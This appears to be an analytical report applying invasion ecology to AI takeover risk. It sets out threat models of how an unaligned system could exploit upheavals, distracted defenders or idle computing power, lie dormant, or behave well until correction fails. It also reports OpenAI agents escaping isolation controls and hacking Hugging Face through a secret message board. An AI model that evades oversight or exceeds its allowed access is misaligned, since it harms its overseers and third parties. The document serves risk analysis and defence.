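An invader may also change conditions for the species that arrive after it. When exotic species help one another invade, ecologists call it "invasional meltdown". In *Increasing and fluctuating resource availability enhances invasional meltdown*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how plants responded to increasing densities of *Conyza canadensis*, a North American annual that has invaded much of Eurasia. They compared eight other exotic species with eight species native to Eurasia, and varied both the amount of nutrients and whether the supply fluctuated.

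When *Conyza* was more abundant, it suppressed the natives more and helped the other exotics more. Both effects were stronger when nutrients were high and fluctuating. Exotic species often increase soil resources, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this could help more exotics invade while holding back natives. This would resemble the cycle between cheatgrass and fire.

These exotics did better as their neighbour became more abundant. Fast growth alone does not easily explain this, though it could explain why exotics lose less than natives to a crowded neighbour. The neighbour might have helped them through soil microbes or nutrients, for example. But the experiment tested only one such neighbour, in artificial conditions, and another invader might suppress natives and exotics alike.

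Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Invasive plant richness and abundance synergistically amplify co-invasion success*, tested combinations of up to three invasive species. They found that having more invasive species and more invasive plants strengthened each other's effect on the success of further invaders. This extends the evidence for meltdown beyond a single helper species. But a larger set of invaders is more likely to include one very helpful species, so not every invader may contribute to the benefit.

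By contrast, Botany One's *Invasive species in Taiwan* (2024) describes a greenhouse experiment by Oduor, Yu and Liu in which invasive plants helped each other under stress but competed and performed poorly in nutrient-rich soil. Native plants also helped the invaders under stress. This fits the stress-gradient hypothesis, which holds that plants are more likely to help their neighbours in harsh conditions. For example, one plant's shade may keep another from drying out on poor ground but deprive it of light on rich ground.

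Water had a different effect from nutrients in that experiment. Invaders did better than natives when well watered, but drought removed the advantage. Knowing only that resources increased is therefore not enough to predict whether newcomers will benefit.

*Increases in multiple resources promote competitive ability of naturalized non-native plants* reports experiments in which plants competed more strongly with their own species than with others. A non-native that becomes dominant should therefore suffer increasingly from its own crowding, which may limit its spread. Whether that leaves room for natives or for other non-natives may depend on effects like those of *Conyza*.

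### Nutrients that favoured the residents

A fast-growing resident can gain more from extra nutrients than the newcomer does. Xu and colleagues tested this in *Soil nutrient limitation and natural enemies promote the establishment of alien species*. They planted 288 pots, each with a single plant from one of nine alien species in the centre and six native plants of different species around it. Half the pots received a single dose of fertiliser, and half received insecticide and fungicide to suppress the plants' natural enemies.

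After ten weeks, fertiliser had increased the aliens' biomass by 258% and the natives' by 528%, so the aliens' share of the total fell from 58.9% to 45.3%. As in the example at the start of this section, the newcomer grew, but its share fell because the residents grew faster.

One native, *Glechoma longituba*, a relative of mint, grew much more in the fertilised pots, which left biomass less evenly divided among the natives. Xu and colleagues think this strong competitor took up resources the aliens would otherwise have used. They add that most of the alien species had first invaded nutrient-poor ground, so these species may be better suited to low nutrient levels than to high ones. Suppressing natural enemies slightly reduced the aliens' share, but the evidence for this effect was borderline ($P = 0.069$).

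Xu and colleagues suggest that nutrient pollution may strengthen native communities' resistance to invasion, whereas Seabloom expects it to increase exotic dominance. The Nutrient Network is a better guide to grasslands in general because it covers many communities over many years. The pot experiment was short and used the same six natives throughout, and the aliens did not all respond alike. The aliens were also planted as young plants, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether their seeds could have established. Still, it shows that even a single pulse of nutrients can favour the residents if one of them grows fast enough.

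The Nutrient Network has also compared the leaves of native and alien plants. In *Successful alien plant species exhibit functional dissimilarity from natives*, Milanović, Bakker and Biederman (2025) found that successful aliens differed from natives in their leaf traits under varied climates but not under increased nutrients. The traits included specific leaf area (leaf area divided by dry mass), which is usually high in fast-growing plants. The result fits the idea that rich soil favours the same kinds of leaves in native and alien species, but plants with similar leaves can still differ in their roots, seeds and enemies.

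### Predicting which species will benefit

Measuring unused resources and how quickly resident plants recover can help predict whether seeds will establish on a patch of ground. These measurements explain why digging helped newcomers in both Montana and La Pampa, and why the effect lasted longer in Montana. But the amount of available nitrate and light is not enough to predict whether cheatgrass, a native annual or a surviving bunchgrass will use them, because that also depends on which seeds are present and on each species' traits.

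Zheng and colleagues found that, for *Chromolaena*, the residents' origin can matter as well. A newcomer may therefore have an advantage in one community but not in another, even when both communities leave the same amount of nitrogen unused.

The team in Montana and La Pampa sowed only exotic seed, so their experiment could not test whether origin itself matters. To test this, researchers could sow equal numbers of native and exotic annuals, matched for seed size and growth rate, on cleared ground in several regions. If both groups did equally well, the usual advantage of exotics would come from the kinds of species people have moved and the number of seeds they have spread. If the exotics still did better, the researchers would need to look for causes such as fewer natural enemies, more helpful soil microbes or help from other invaders.

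## The question put to AI: what would be resident, resource and opening

Some researchers have already applied ecology to computers. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) draws on immune systems and biodiversity for ways to protect networks from malicious software. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models how a population of misaligned AI agents might grow or decline. Neither paper deals with disturbances or resource pulses, so applying Davis and colleagues' theory to AI means arguing by an analogy that neither paper proposes.

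Writers on AI have argued for longer about the simpler question of whether AI systems under human oversight, if they come first, can keep a later unaligned system from gaining power.

### Why coming first might be enough

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a possible "first-mover effect" in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him as saying that the future might depend mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crossed a key threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. A friendly system that crossed it first could prevent unfriendly ones from being created. In ecological terms, the first resident would permanently close the site to invaders, and a later disturbance would matter only if it damaged that resident.

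Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), suggested an argument that does not require a single winner. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, posted as paulfchristiano (2019), he considered the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans would have an analogous strategy that gained them about as much flexible influence.

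The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Outside games, the assumption amounts to a claim about growth rates, which determine the late system's share of resources just as they determine a newcomer's share of biomass during an invasion window. If the incumbents can copy anything the late system does, they grow at least as fast, and its share never rises. A large head start protects them only while they grow about as fast as the late system. Suppose the late system starts with 1% of all resources. If both sides double every month, it still has 1% after a year. If it doubles every month while the incumbents grow by half,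 it has 24% after a year.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats power as roughly the same thing as flexible influence. It argues that humanity starts with all the power and presumably does not want to give it up, so losing it would require a mistake. An upheaval might take resources from the incumbents without anyone choosing to give them up, although failing to prepare for one could also count as a mistake.

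### Reasons the incumbents might not keep up

Replying to Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that the assumption looked more like a goal that people would have to work to achieve. If that proved too hard, Dai suggested, it might be better to prevent unaligned systems from arising, for instance by coordinating governments.

Dai also saw a tension between obedience and competitiveness. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also act on the mistaken ones, which an unaligned rival can exploit. Some strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand and copy. Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something like gaining influence the user could later use for any purpose, rather than an instruction to start a car company. The AI that people deployed would learn how to value resources from an even more capable AI,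 so it could identify useful resources as well as an unaligned system could.

Christiano himself raised the further worry that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The newcomer would then not need an opening, nor would it need to steal anything. Plants have no equivalent of this, since a seedling cannot persuade the grass beside it to give up its nitrogen.

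Later writers stressed what incumbents would refuse to do. The first post of Steven Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022) lists advantages that out-of-control AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs that can do most of the intellectual work people do) would have over good ones. Out-of-control AGIs could steal, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and they would not have to coordinate human groups that disagree with one another.

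The law would restrain defensive AI systems more than the dangerous rivals they are meant to stop. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defensive systems would answer to people and companies who are legally liable for what the systems do. If a defensive system broke the law to stop a rival, the public backlash might grow with the system's power, perhaps until it could not act even slightly outside the law without itself taking over. Incumbents would then not use a rival's illegal strategies, even if they could copy them in principle.

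These restraints do not mean the late system would grow faster overall. Incumbents can use courts, sign contracts openly and ask a cloud company to close an account, while a system in hiding has to spend effort on staying hidden. Still, the two sides would use different strategies, so a proof about symmetrical games is little help in judging which strategies work better.

Research on economic competition raises doubts about the head start. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish temporary first-mover gains in AGI from advantages that reinforce themselves. The incumbency argument depends on the lasting kind. Another RAND paper suggests that if AI accidents are common, later adopters who manage AI's risks better could overtake the early movers. Both papers are about firms and countries, but accidents that weaken early movers could help an unaligned newcomer as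 well as a careful competitor.

Some resources have no incumbent yet. Forethought, a research group, lists scarce orbital slots among the first-mover advantages in its notes for a podcast on industry in space. Until somebody occupies such a resource, a newcomer could use it without waiting for a disturbance, just as a deep-rooted plant could use water that a meadow of shallow-rooted plants never reaches.

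### Matching the terms

The ecological terms correspond to AI roughly as follows.

| In a plant community | In the AI transition |
|---|---|
| Community | The AI systems and organisations that draw on the same computing power, money and attention |
| Resident | An incumbent system, with the organisation that runs it |
| Invader | A late unaligned system |
| Propagule pressure | How many unaligned systems or copies appear, and how often |
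| Disturbance | An event that disables incumbents, such as a cyberattack that shuts down several of them |
| Resource pulse | A sudden addition, such as a data centre that opens before it has customers |
| Recapture | Incumbents taking up the freed or added resources |
| Invasibility | The chance that a newly arrived system gains a lasting hold |

Ecologists can usually point to an individual plant, but an individual AI system could be a program, a set of running copies or a whole company. Madhavapeddy and colleagues compare single machines to cells and a whole service, such as Google, to an organism. Crawley and Tanaka use a definition that suits invasions better. They count a system as a member of the population only if it is active and can help add more members. A controller and its subagents count as one member when they act as one system. A copied file of model weights does not count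 until it runs, and is like a seed that may or may not become an established plant.

The table below gives four candidates for the resource.

| Resource | Who takes it up now | What could leave more of it unused | Recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | AI developers and customers of cloud companies | New data centres without customers, or the failure of a large user | Other users rent the machines |
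| Money | Firms that compete for customers and investors | A flood of new investment, or the collapse of a firm whose customers must go elsewhere | Surviving firms win the spending |
| Unpatched software | Defenders repair flaws, and attackers exploit them | A wave of newly found flaws, or security staff too busy to repair them | Defenders clear the backlog |
| Human trust and attention | Existing services, media and institutions | A scandal that breaks trust, or a crisis that occupies the people who oversee AI | Institutions regain trust and staff return to their work |

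Computing power fits the theory best. An hour on a processor that one program uses is unavailable to any other program, like nitrate that a root has absorbed. An unused hour is lost, like sunlight on bare soil. But idle computing power is not always available to a newcomer, because processors have owners. Any root can absorb loose nitrogen, whereas a newcomer must pay for a processor or break into it.

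Money has owners too, and they can save it, so a company's unspent cash isn't available to a stranger. Money that a company is ready to spend but hasn't committed to a supplier is closer to the unused resources that invading species exploit, because a newcomer could earn some of it by doing ordinary work under a false identity.

Software flaws fit the idea of a resource less well, because one intruder can use a flaw without depriving the next. Madhavapeddy and colleagues note that the availability of resources does not control the number of machines on a network, and that infected machines can lie dormant for years. A flaw is closer to one of Johnstone's missing barriers than to a nutrient. The balance of supply and uptake still applies to repairs, though. If people find 50 flaws a week and defenders fix 50, the backlog stays level, but if people suddenly find 500, it grows and takes time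 to clear.

Most machines on the Internet run the same few pieces of software, so one flaw can expose millions of them, and attackers have exploited such flaws within minutes. Madhavapeddy and colleagues suggest a local defence in which machines scan their neighbours, then isolate or repair the infected ones. Each defender would have only a few machines to check, while an attacker has to search whole networks. The idea is still a thought experiment. A defender that cannot tell a pacemaker from a light bulb might disconnect the pacemaker, and alerts between defenders could reveal to an attacker how a flaw works.

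Attention is limited in much the same way as processor time, since an engineer who spends an hour on one alarm cannot spend it on another. It can fall short of what is needed even without a crisis. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* described a world that grows hard for people to follow because its AI systems are numerous, fast and expert in their fields. People now usually have to understand an AI system quite well to deploy it, but AI may take over that work too. A gradual loss of understanding resembles the lasting pressures that weaken sagebrush perennials for decades before a fire.

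Trust is harder to treat as a quantity. When people stop believing one source, they may trust another more, or they may trust nobody. In *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024) built a simulated social network to study whether AI-generated content might come to dominate the web. Its agents change their messaging strategies through an evolutionary process, and beliefs spread by contagion. An experimenter could test for openings in such a simulation by removing a popular source and introducing a new one at different times afterwards, as Symons and Arnott did with zooplankton.

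### When a large user collapses

The figures in this example are invented. Cloud companies in one region can supply 100 units of computing power a week. Customers use 96, which leaves 4 idle. An unaligned system that arrives late needs 10 units to run and earn enough to pay for them, so it cannot get started.

Then an AI company that was using 30 units goes bankrupt. The machines are undamaged, so supply is still 100, but uptake falls to 66 and availability rises to 34. The opening lasts until other customers take up enough to bring availability below 10.

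| What happens after the collapse | Idle at once | Idle after 2 weeks | Idle after 4 weeks | Idle after 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others take up 5 more units each week | 34 | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| Others take up 15 more units each week | 34 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The bankrupt company's machines shut down | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row the window lasts (34 − 10)/5 = 4.8 weeks, and in the second it lasts 1.6 weeks. The third row has no window, because supply and uptake fall by the same amount. If a creditor restarted those machines before finding customers for them, a window would open then, much as a severe drought opens a grassland to invaders only after the rain returns.

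The system also has to keep running once the spare capacity is gone. Prices would probably rise by the sixth week, and it would need to earn enough to keep paying. A cloud company that discovered what it was hosting could also close the account at once, a danger few plants face. This would remove the system much faster than competition would.

The figure of 10 units matters because if the system could run on 3, the usual idle capacity would be enough without an upheaval. Similarly, some of the large-seeded species at Buxton established about as well in undisturbed turf as in disturbed turf. The less capacity a dangerous system needs, the less protection incumbents get from keeping most of the machines busy.

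### Taking what others are using

The example assumes that the late system rents machines that others leave idle. If it can break into machines already in use, then having every machine in use does not keep it out. Davis and colleagues had a similar doubt about animals, because an animal can drive a resident away from its food.

Crawley and Tanaka's model describes this kind of growth. Its agents gain computing power by hacking and use it to deploy more agents. If the agents collaborate on each attempt, their number $N$ changes according to

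$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the average length of an attempt, $p(N)$ is the chance that it succeeds, $\kappa$ is the average number of agents that a success adds for each existing agent, and $\mu$ is the fraction of agents lost in the meantime. Agents are lost when, for example, their credentials expire or someone detects them and shuts them down.

If every agent works alone, its chance of success does not depend on how many others there are. The population grows if that chance exceeds $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if it does not, whether there are ten agents or ten thousand. Collaboration changes this because a larger group can search more possibilities at once. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

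$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate that testers measured with $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$ expresses how much a group gains from size. The population then has a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - \mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

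Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect. In the paper's illustration, testers find that 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. With $\beta$ at 0.035, the critical size is about 463 agents. The testers would see a population that dies out and might wrongly conclude that a larger one would too.

Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory, and the illustration is not an estimate for any real system. Some studies have found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents or the amount of computation, including one that tested up to 1,024 agents on reproducing software, but none measured how well agents add further agents. The model also assumes that computing power, credentials and systems to recruit never become scarce, so it leaves out the competition for resources on which Davis and colleagues built their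 theory.

An upheaval could still create an opening in this model by lowering $\mu$, because security staff dealing with a war or a blackout might find fewer rogue agents. We can gauge the effect by setting $\kappa$ at 1 in the paper's illustration and supposing that an upheaval reduces the losses.

| Agents lost during each attempt | Critical population |
|---|---|
| 20% | 463 |
| 15% | 82 |
| 10% | 16 |

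A population of 100 agents would normally shrink. If losses fell to 10%, it would grow to about 190 after ten attempts and reach 463 after about twenty. If the defenders recovered after ten attempts, the agents would start to decline again, like a newcomer in damaged turf when the resident regrows. If the defenders took more than twenty attempts to recover, the population would be large enough to keep growing even after the defences returned to full strength, so a short opening could have a permanent effect.

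Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing", increasing the number of deployed agents gradually while measuring how their abilities change. They also recommend testing whether a population could expand by itself. If losses depend on the defenders' attention, a test in calm conditions would overestimate the safe size, so testers would need to repeat it with the defenders understaffed or some monitoring switched off.

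Idle processors matter less as an opening if an AI system can steal computing power, because keeping processors busy does little to stop a system that can seize them. But the system may still do best during upheaval, when its opponents are distracted and their defences lapse. Anyone looking for openings should therefore measure how quickly people detect intruders as well as how many machines are idle.

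### Reserves and warnings

Companies and governments can deliberately prepare for a disturbance, unlike a meadow dug up by a gopher, though some meadow plants can regrow from their roots. In the invented bankruptcy, customers with cash and staff ready to expand took up 15 units a week instead of 5, which shortened the window by two-thirds. Defenders could also train reserve staff or agree in advance who may disconnect a compromised data centre, so that legal limits on defensive AI cause less delay.

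To do this in time, they need some idea of when trouble is coming. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, presents a model of what the group calls the oversight race. EleutherAI offers it as a proof of concept for only one part of an early-warning system. Such a warning would not need to predict the exact event, because a forecast that human oversight was falling behind would be a reason to keep more reserves whatever the next upheaval was.

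Competition makes it expensive to keep resources in reserve. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes companies under intense pressure to release their models in mid-2027. Some executives want to give engineers more time to fix faults, and would rather use scarce computing power for research than for serving customers. Others argue that the first company to release will attract the revenue and investment. The incentive is real enough, because a company that keeps machines idle for emergencies pays for them while a rival uses its own to grow.

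Dai's objection about obedience also applies here. An AI system that follows its owner's narrow wishes might advise selling spare capacity because that raises profits this quarter. On Christiano's account, a well-designed system would understand that the owner also wants to stay in control, and would keep some of that capacity in reserve. Whether incumbents hold reserves may depend on which kind of system people build.

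Reserves also fail if the same event disables everyone who holds them. Suppose a flaw in shared software stops most of the customers' systems in the region with 100 units but leaves the machines intact, so uptake falls from 96 units to 16. If the survivors expand by 7.5% a week, they need about 24 weeks to leave fewer than 10 units idle. After the bankruptcy, customers growing at that rate would have needed a little over four weeks. Survivors were similarly important in the sagebrush experiments, where burning freed little water or nitrate if the perennial herbs were still alive.

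### Upheavals that the newcomer causes

Byrnes lists wars and blackouts among the things an out-of-control AGI could cause. Such an AGI might make its own opening, as cheatgrass does by fuelling fires. But cheatgrass has to establish itself before it can fuel a fire, and an AI system able to start a war has probably already gained much of what an opening would give it. The possibility matters more where a small effort has a large effect, for example if a few false alarms could occupy most of the people who watch for intruders.

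Causing damage also carries risks for the system that does it. A blackout that stopped half the data centres in a region would reduce supply and uptake together, as in the third row of the bankruptcy table, and might shut down the newcomer's own machines. As Chesson and Huntly objected, harsh conditions that weaken the residents may weaken the newcomer just as much. A system that wanted to gain from an upheaval would do better with one that distracted or discredited the incumbents without cutting off the electricity.

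### Whether it must already be there

Building a powerful AI system takes time, so the systems that benefit from an upheaval would mostly be those that already exist when it begins. If a window lasts five weeks and a new system takes a year to develop, a project that starts when the window opens will finish long after it closes.

An invading AI that was not running could wait in storage, as seeds wait in the soil. A file of model weights needs neither processors nor attention until someone, or another program, starts it. Infected machines that stay dormant for years show that software can persist this way. But a stored AI becomes less effective over time, because defenders repair the flaws it would have used, stolen credentials expire, and incumbents that have improved may recognise its methods.

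The invader could also already be at work inside the community. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that training, like competitive economies and natural ecosystems, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. An AI system with such patterns does best by behaving well while people can still correct a failure. As automation spreads, society may become unable to recover if many automated systems fail together, and the system would then have much less reason to cooperate. He thought such a catastrophe would be most likely when society was unusually vulnerable, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

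This is the closest the alignment literature discussed here comes to an invasion window, but the system is already in place, with customers, machines and its overseers' trust. People had mistakenly counted it among the incumbents, and keeping newcomers out would not help against it. An upheaval would matter because it reduced people's ability to correct the system, so the loss of the people and machines needed for recovery would be a better indicator of the danger than the amount of idle computing power.

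An upheaval may bring more newcomers as well as create openings for them. A company that has just lost its lead, or sees a rival collapse, may release a model before its engineers have finished testing it. In the earlier example of a meadow and its seeds, openings and arrivals were independent and coincided about once in 20 years. If early releases doubled the chance of an unaligned system in years with openings, and the odds were otherwise the same, the two would coincide about once in ten years. Ecologists studying roadside weeds also have to separate the effect of openings from the effect of more arrivals. To do this for AI, an investigator would need to know when each system was built and how well its makers tested it, as well as what the upheaval left unguarded or unused.

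## 2026: episodes of upheaval in AI examined as possible openings

Four episodes in 2026 resemble the disturbances and resource pulses that ecologists study. AI systems began finding software flaws faster than people could fix them. Agents run by the AI developer OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Technology companies were also spending on computing capacity faster than other firms were adopting AI. For each episode, we can ask what resource was freed or added, who failed to use it, how long it went unused, and whether a newcomer was there to benefit.

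### Flaws found faster than people fix them

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave a limited group of partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. A month later, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic concluded that the main limit on software security had become checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

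Many of these flaws had been in the software for years, but people or programs could now find and use more of them, much as a fire releases nutrients already in the plants and soil.

Open-source maintainers have not kept up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals Anthropic had published by 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

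| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week, so the backlog tripled. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws and patches continued at the same rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years.

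Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws, or 61%, had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic gave a much shorter average of two weeks for patching a serious flaw, but at that point maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the flaws that were still unpatched.

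The real backlog may be smaller than the table suggests, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an independent check may be false alarms. But it had found almost 38,000 possible flaws and had not yet reported most of them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details that would let others check its claims.

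Some projects now accept fewer reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how backlogs forced bug-reporting programmes to close, including one run by cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly. In the terms of Davis and colleagues, supply rose while uptake, here the repair of flaws, may have fallen. However, closing a reporting programme could also give maintainers more time to repair known flaws, so the closures are not clear evidence that repairs slowed.

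### The delay before users install a patch

A patch protects only the people who install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the telecommunications company Verizon's yearly study of security breaches. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers use, down from 38% a year earlier. The study covers breaches and incidents up to October 2025, before Mythos Preview appeared. Verizon blames the slowdown on the growing number of flaws, so defenders were already falling behind before the pulse of discoveries in 2026.

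The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, which relies largely on a security firm, cites estimates that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch a flaw would have finished about 20 days before the average attack in 2018, but about 36 days after it in 2025. The two averages come from different sets of flaws, so these gaps are approximate.

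Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview turned some published patches into working attacks within hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a publicly downloadable model later did something similar with Firefox fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. A patch can therefore temporarily widen the opening for anyone who has not yet installed it.

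Defenders who rush to close an opening by installing a patch may cause a new disturbance. Security teams often test patches first because a faulty one can crash a system, and many fixes require them to take a service offline. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks partly blamed patches and configuration changes for a series of outages at large companies.

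The newcomers known to be exploiting this opening are human attackers, some of whom use AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how much AI systems can do alone. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

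A later version of Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. The networks were small and undefended, and the model already had access when it started. The tests show that an AI system can carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it could survive on a network where people were trying to remove it.

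### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents acted against their developer's intentions on real systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking abilities under reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

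A lapse in oversight gave the agents their opening, and OpenAI was already supplying their computing power. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on them.

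The length of the opening depends on when we start counting. OpenAI dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier.

Hugging Face recovered first, closing one route of attack before OpenAI knew that the attacking agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have its credentials revoked. OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked.

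OpenAI also asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes their analysis, which covers only 7–13 July and focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that joined the attack.

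Those numbers bring to mind Crawley and Tanaka's model, in which a group of collaborating agents can grow once it passes a critical size. But OpenAI had started the agents for its tests, so the size of the group doesn't show whether it could have grown on its own. To judge that, investigators would need to know how many more agents each successful break-in added and how many the defenders removed.

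The agents belonged to an incumbent developer, so this is a poor example of a late unaligned system taking advantage of an upheaval. They did not have to find idle processors or earn money to pay for them. The case is closer to Christiano's worry about systems already in place that act against their overseers when correction becomes harder. Preserving OpenAI's share of computing power would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI supplied the computing power the agents used.

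To Hugging Face, however, the agents were newcomers. Whether they count as invaders depends, as in grassland, on where we draw the community's boundary. The incident was an attempted invasion if each company's systems are a separate community, but misbehavior by an existing resident if the community is the whole AI industry.

### OpenAI's training pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, covering training, testing and any use that involved tools. The pause came after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).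 OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A pause of this kind reduces a leading resident's uptake, but it still controls the processors. OpenAI could leave them idle, run other work on them or use them to test its defences. The nearest ecological case might be a meadow whose plants temporarily absorb less water while a fence keeps other plants out.

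Competitors could also gain time from a pause. If OpenAI had been the only company at the frontier and a two-week pause had stopped all its progress, a follower four months behind that carried on as before would have cut its lag to about three and a half months. The actual effect was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training and other leading developers were still working.

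These pauses may also have made an invasion less likely. They stopped OpenAI from producing some new systems that had not been tested enough, so there were fewer possible arrivals, and they gave staff time to strengthen controls. Arrivals and uptake changed together, unlike in a field experiment where every plot is sown equally, so even a clear rise or fall in incidents afterwards would be hard to attribute to either.

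No known account of the pauses describes an unaligned newcomer taking up anything that OpenAI left unused. The August opening, if it was one, ended when training resumed. OpenAI tied the end of the September pause to its safeguards rather than to a date, so the length of that opening is uncertain.

### New data centres and slower adoption

Companies can also create spare capacity by building faster than customers expand their use. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon plan to raise their combined capital spending by 77% in 2026, to $725 billion, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By contrast, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If that rate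 held, the share would grow by about 35% a year.

The difference between 77% and 35% does not mean that many processors are idle. Capital spending pays for land, buildings and equipment, some of which will not operate until later years. Developers use much of their capacity to train models, whether or not other firms have adopted AI. The Census figures count firms and don't measure how much computing each one uses.

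Suppose 18 of 100 firms each use one unit of computing power for AI, and eight months later 22 firms each use two. The share of firms using AI has risen by about a fifth, but their total use of computing power has more than doubled, from 18 units to 44. So new machines could be scarce even while most firms have not adopted AI.

An investigator looking for an opening would have to record how many processors stood idle, for how many hours, and at what price a new customer could use them. The spending and Census figures include none of this. They point to a possible source of unused resources but don't show who failed to take them up or how long recapture would take. They also contain no evidence that an unaligned system used spare capacity.

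### How far behind open-weight models are

An opening helps only systems that arrive before it closes. The lag between the leading closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is one guide to when capable systems might appear outside their developers' control. Users can run open-weight models on private machines, remove their safeguards and keep copies that the developer cannot recall. These models are not necessarily unaligned, but if someone gave one dangerous goals, no company could switch off every copy.

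Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

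AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On separate cyber tasks, they performed about as well as closed models released four and five months before them. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Both were cheaper to use than the closed models AISI compared them with, and safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

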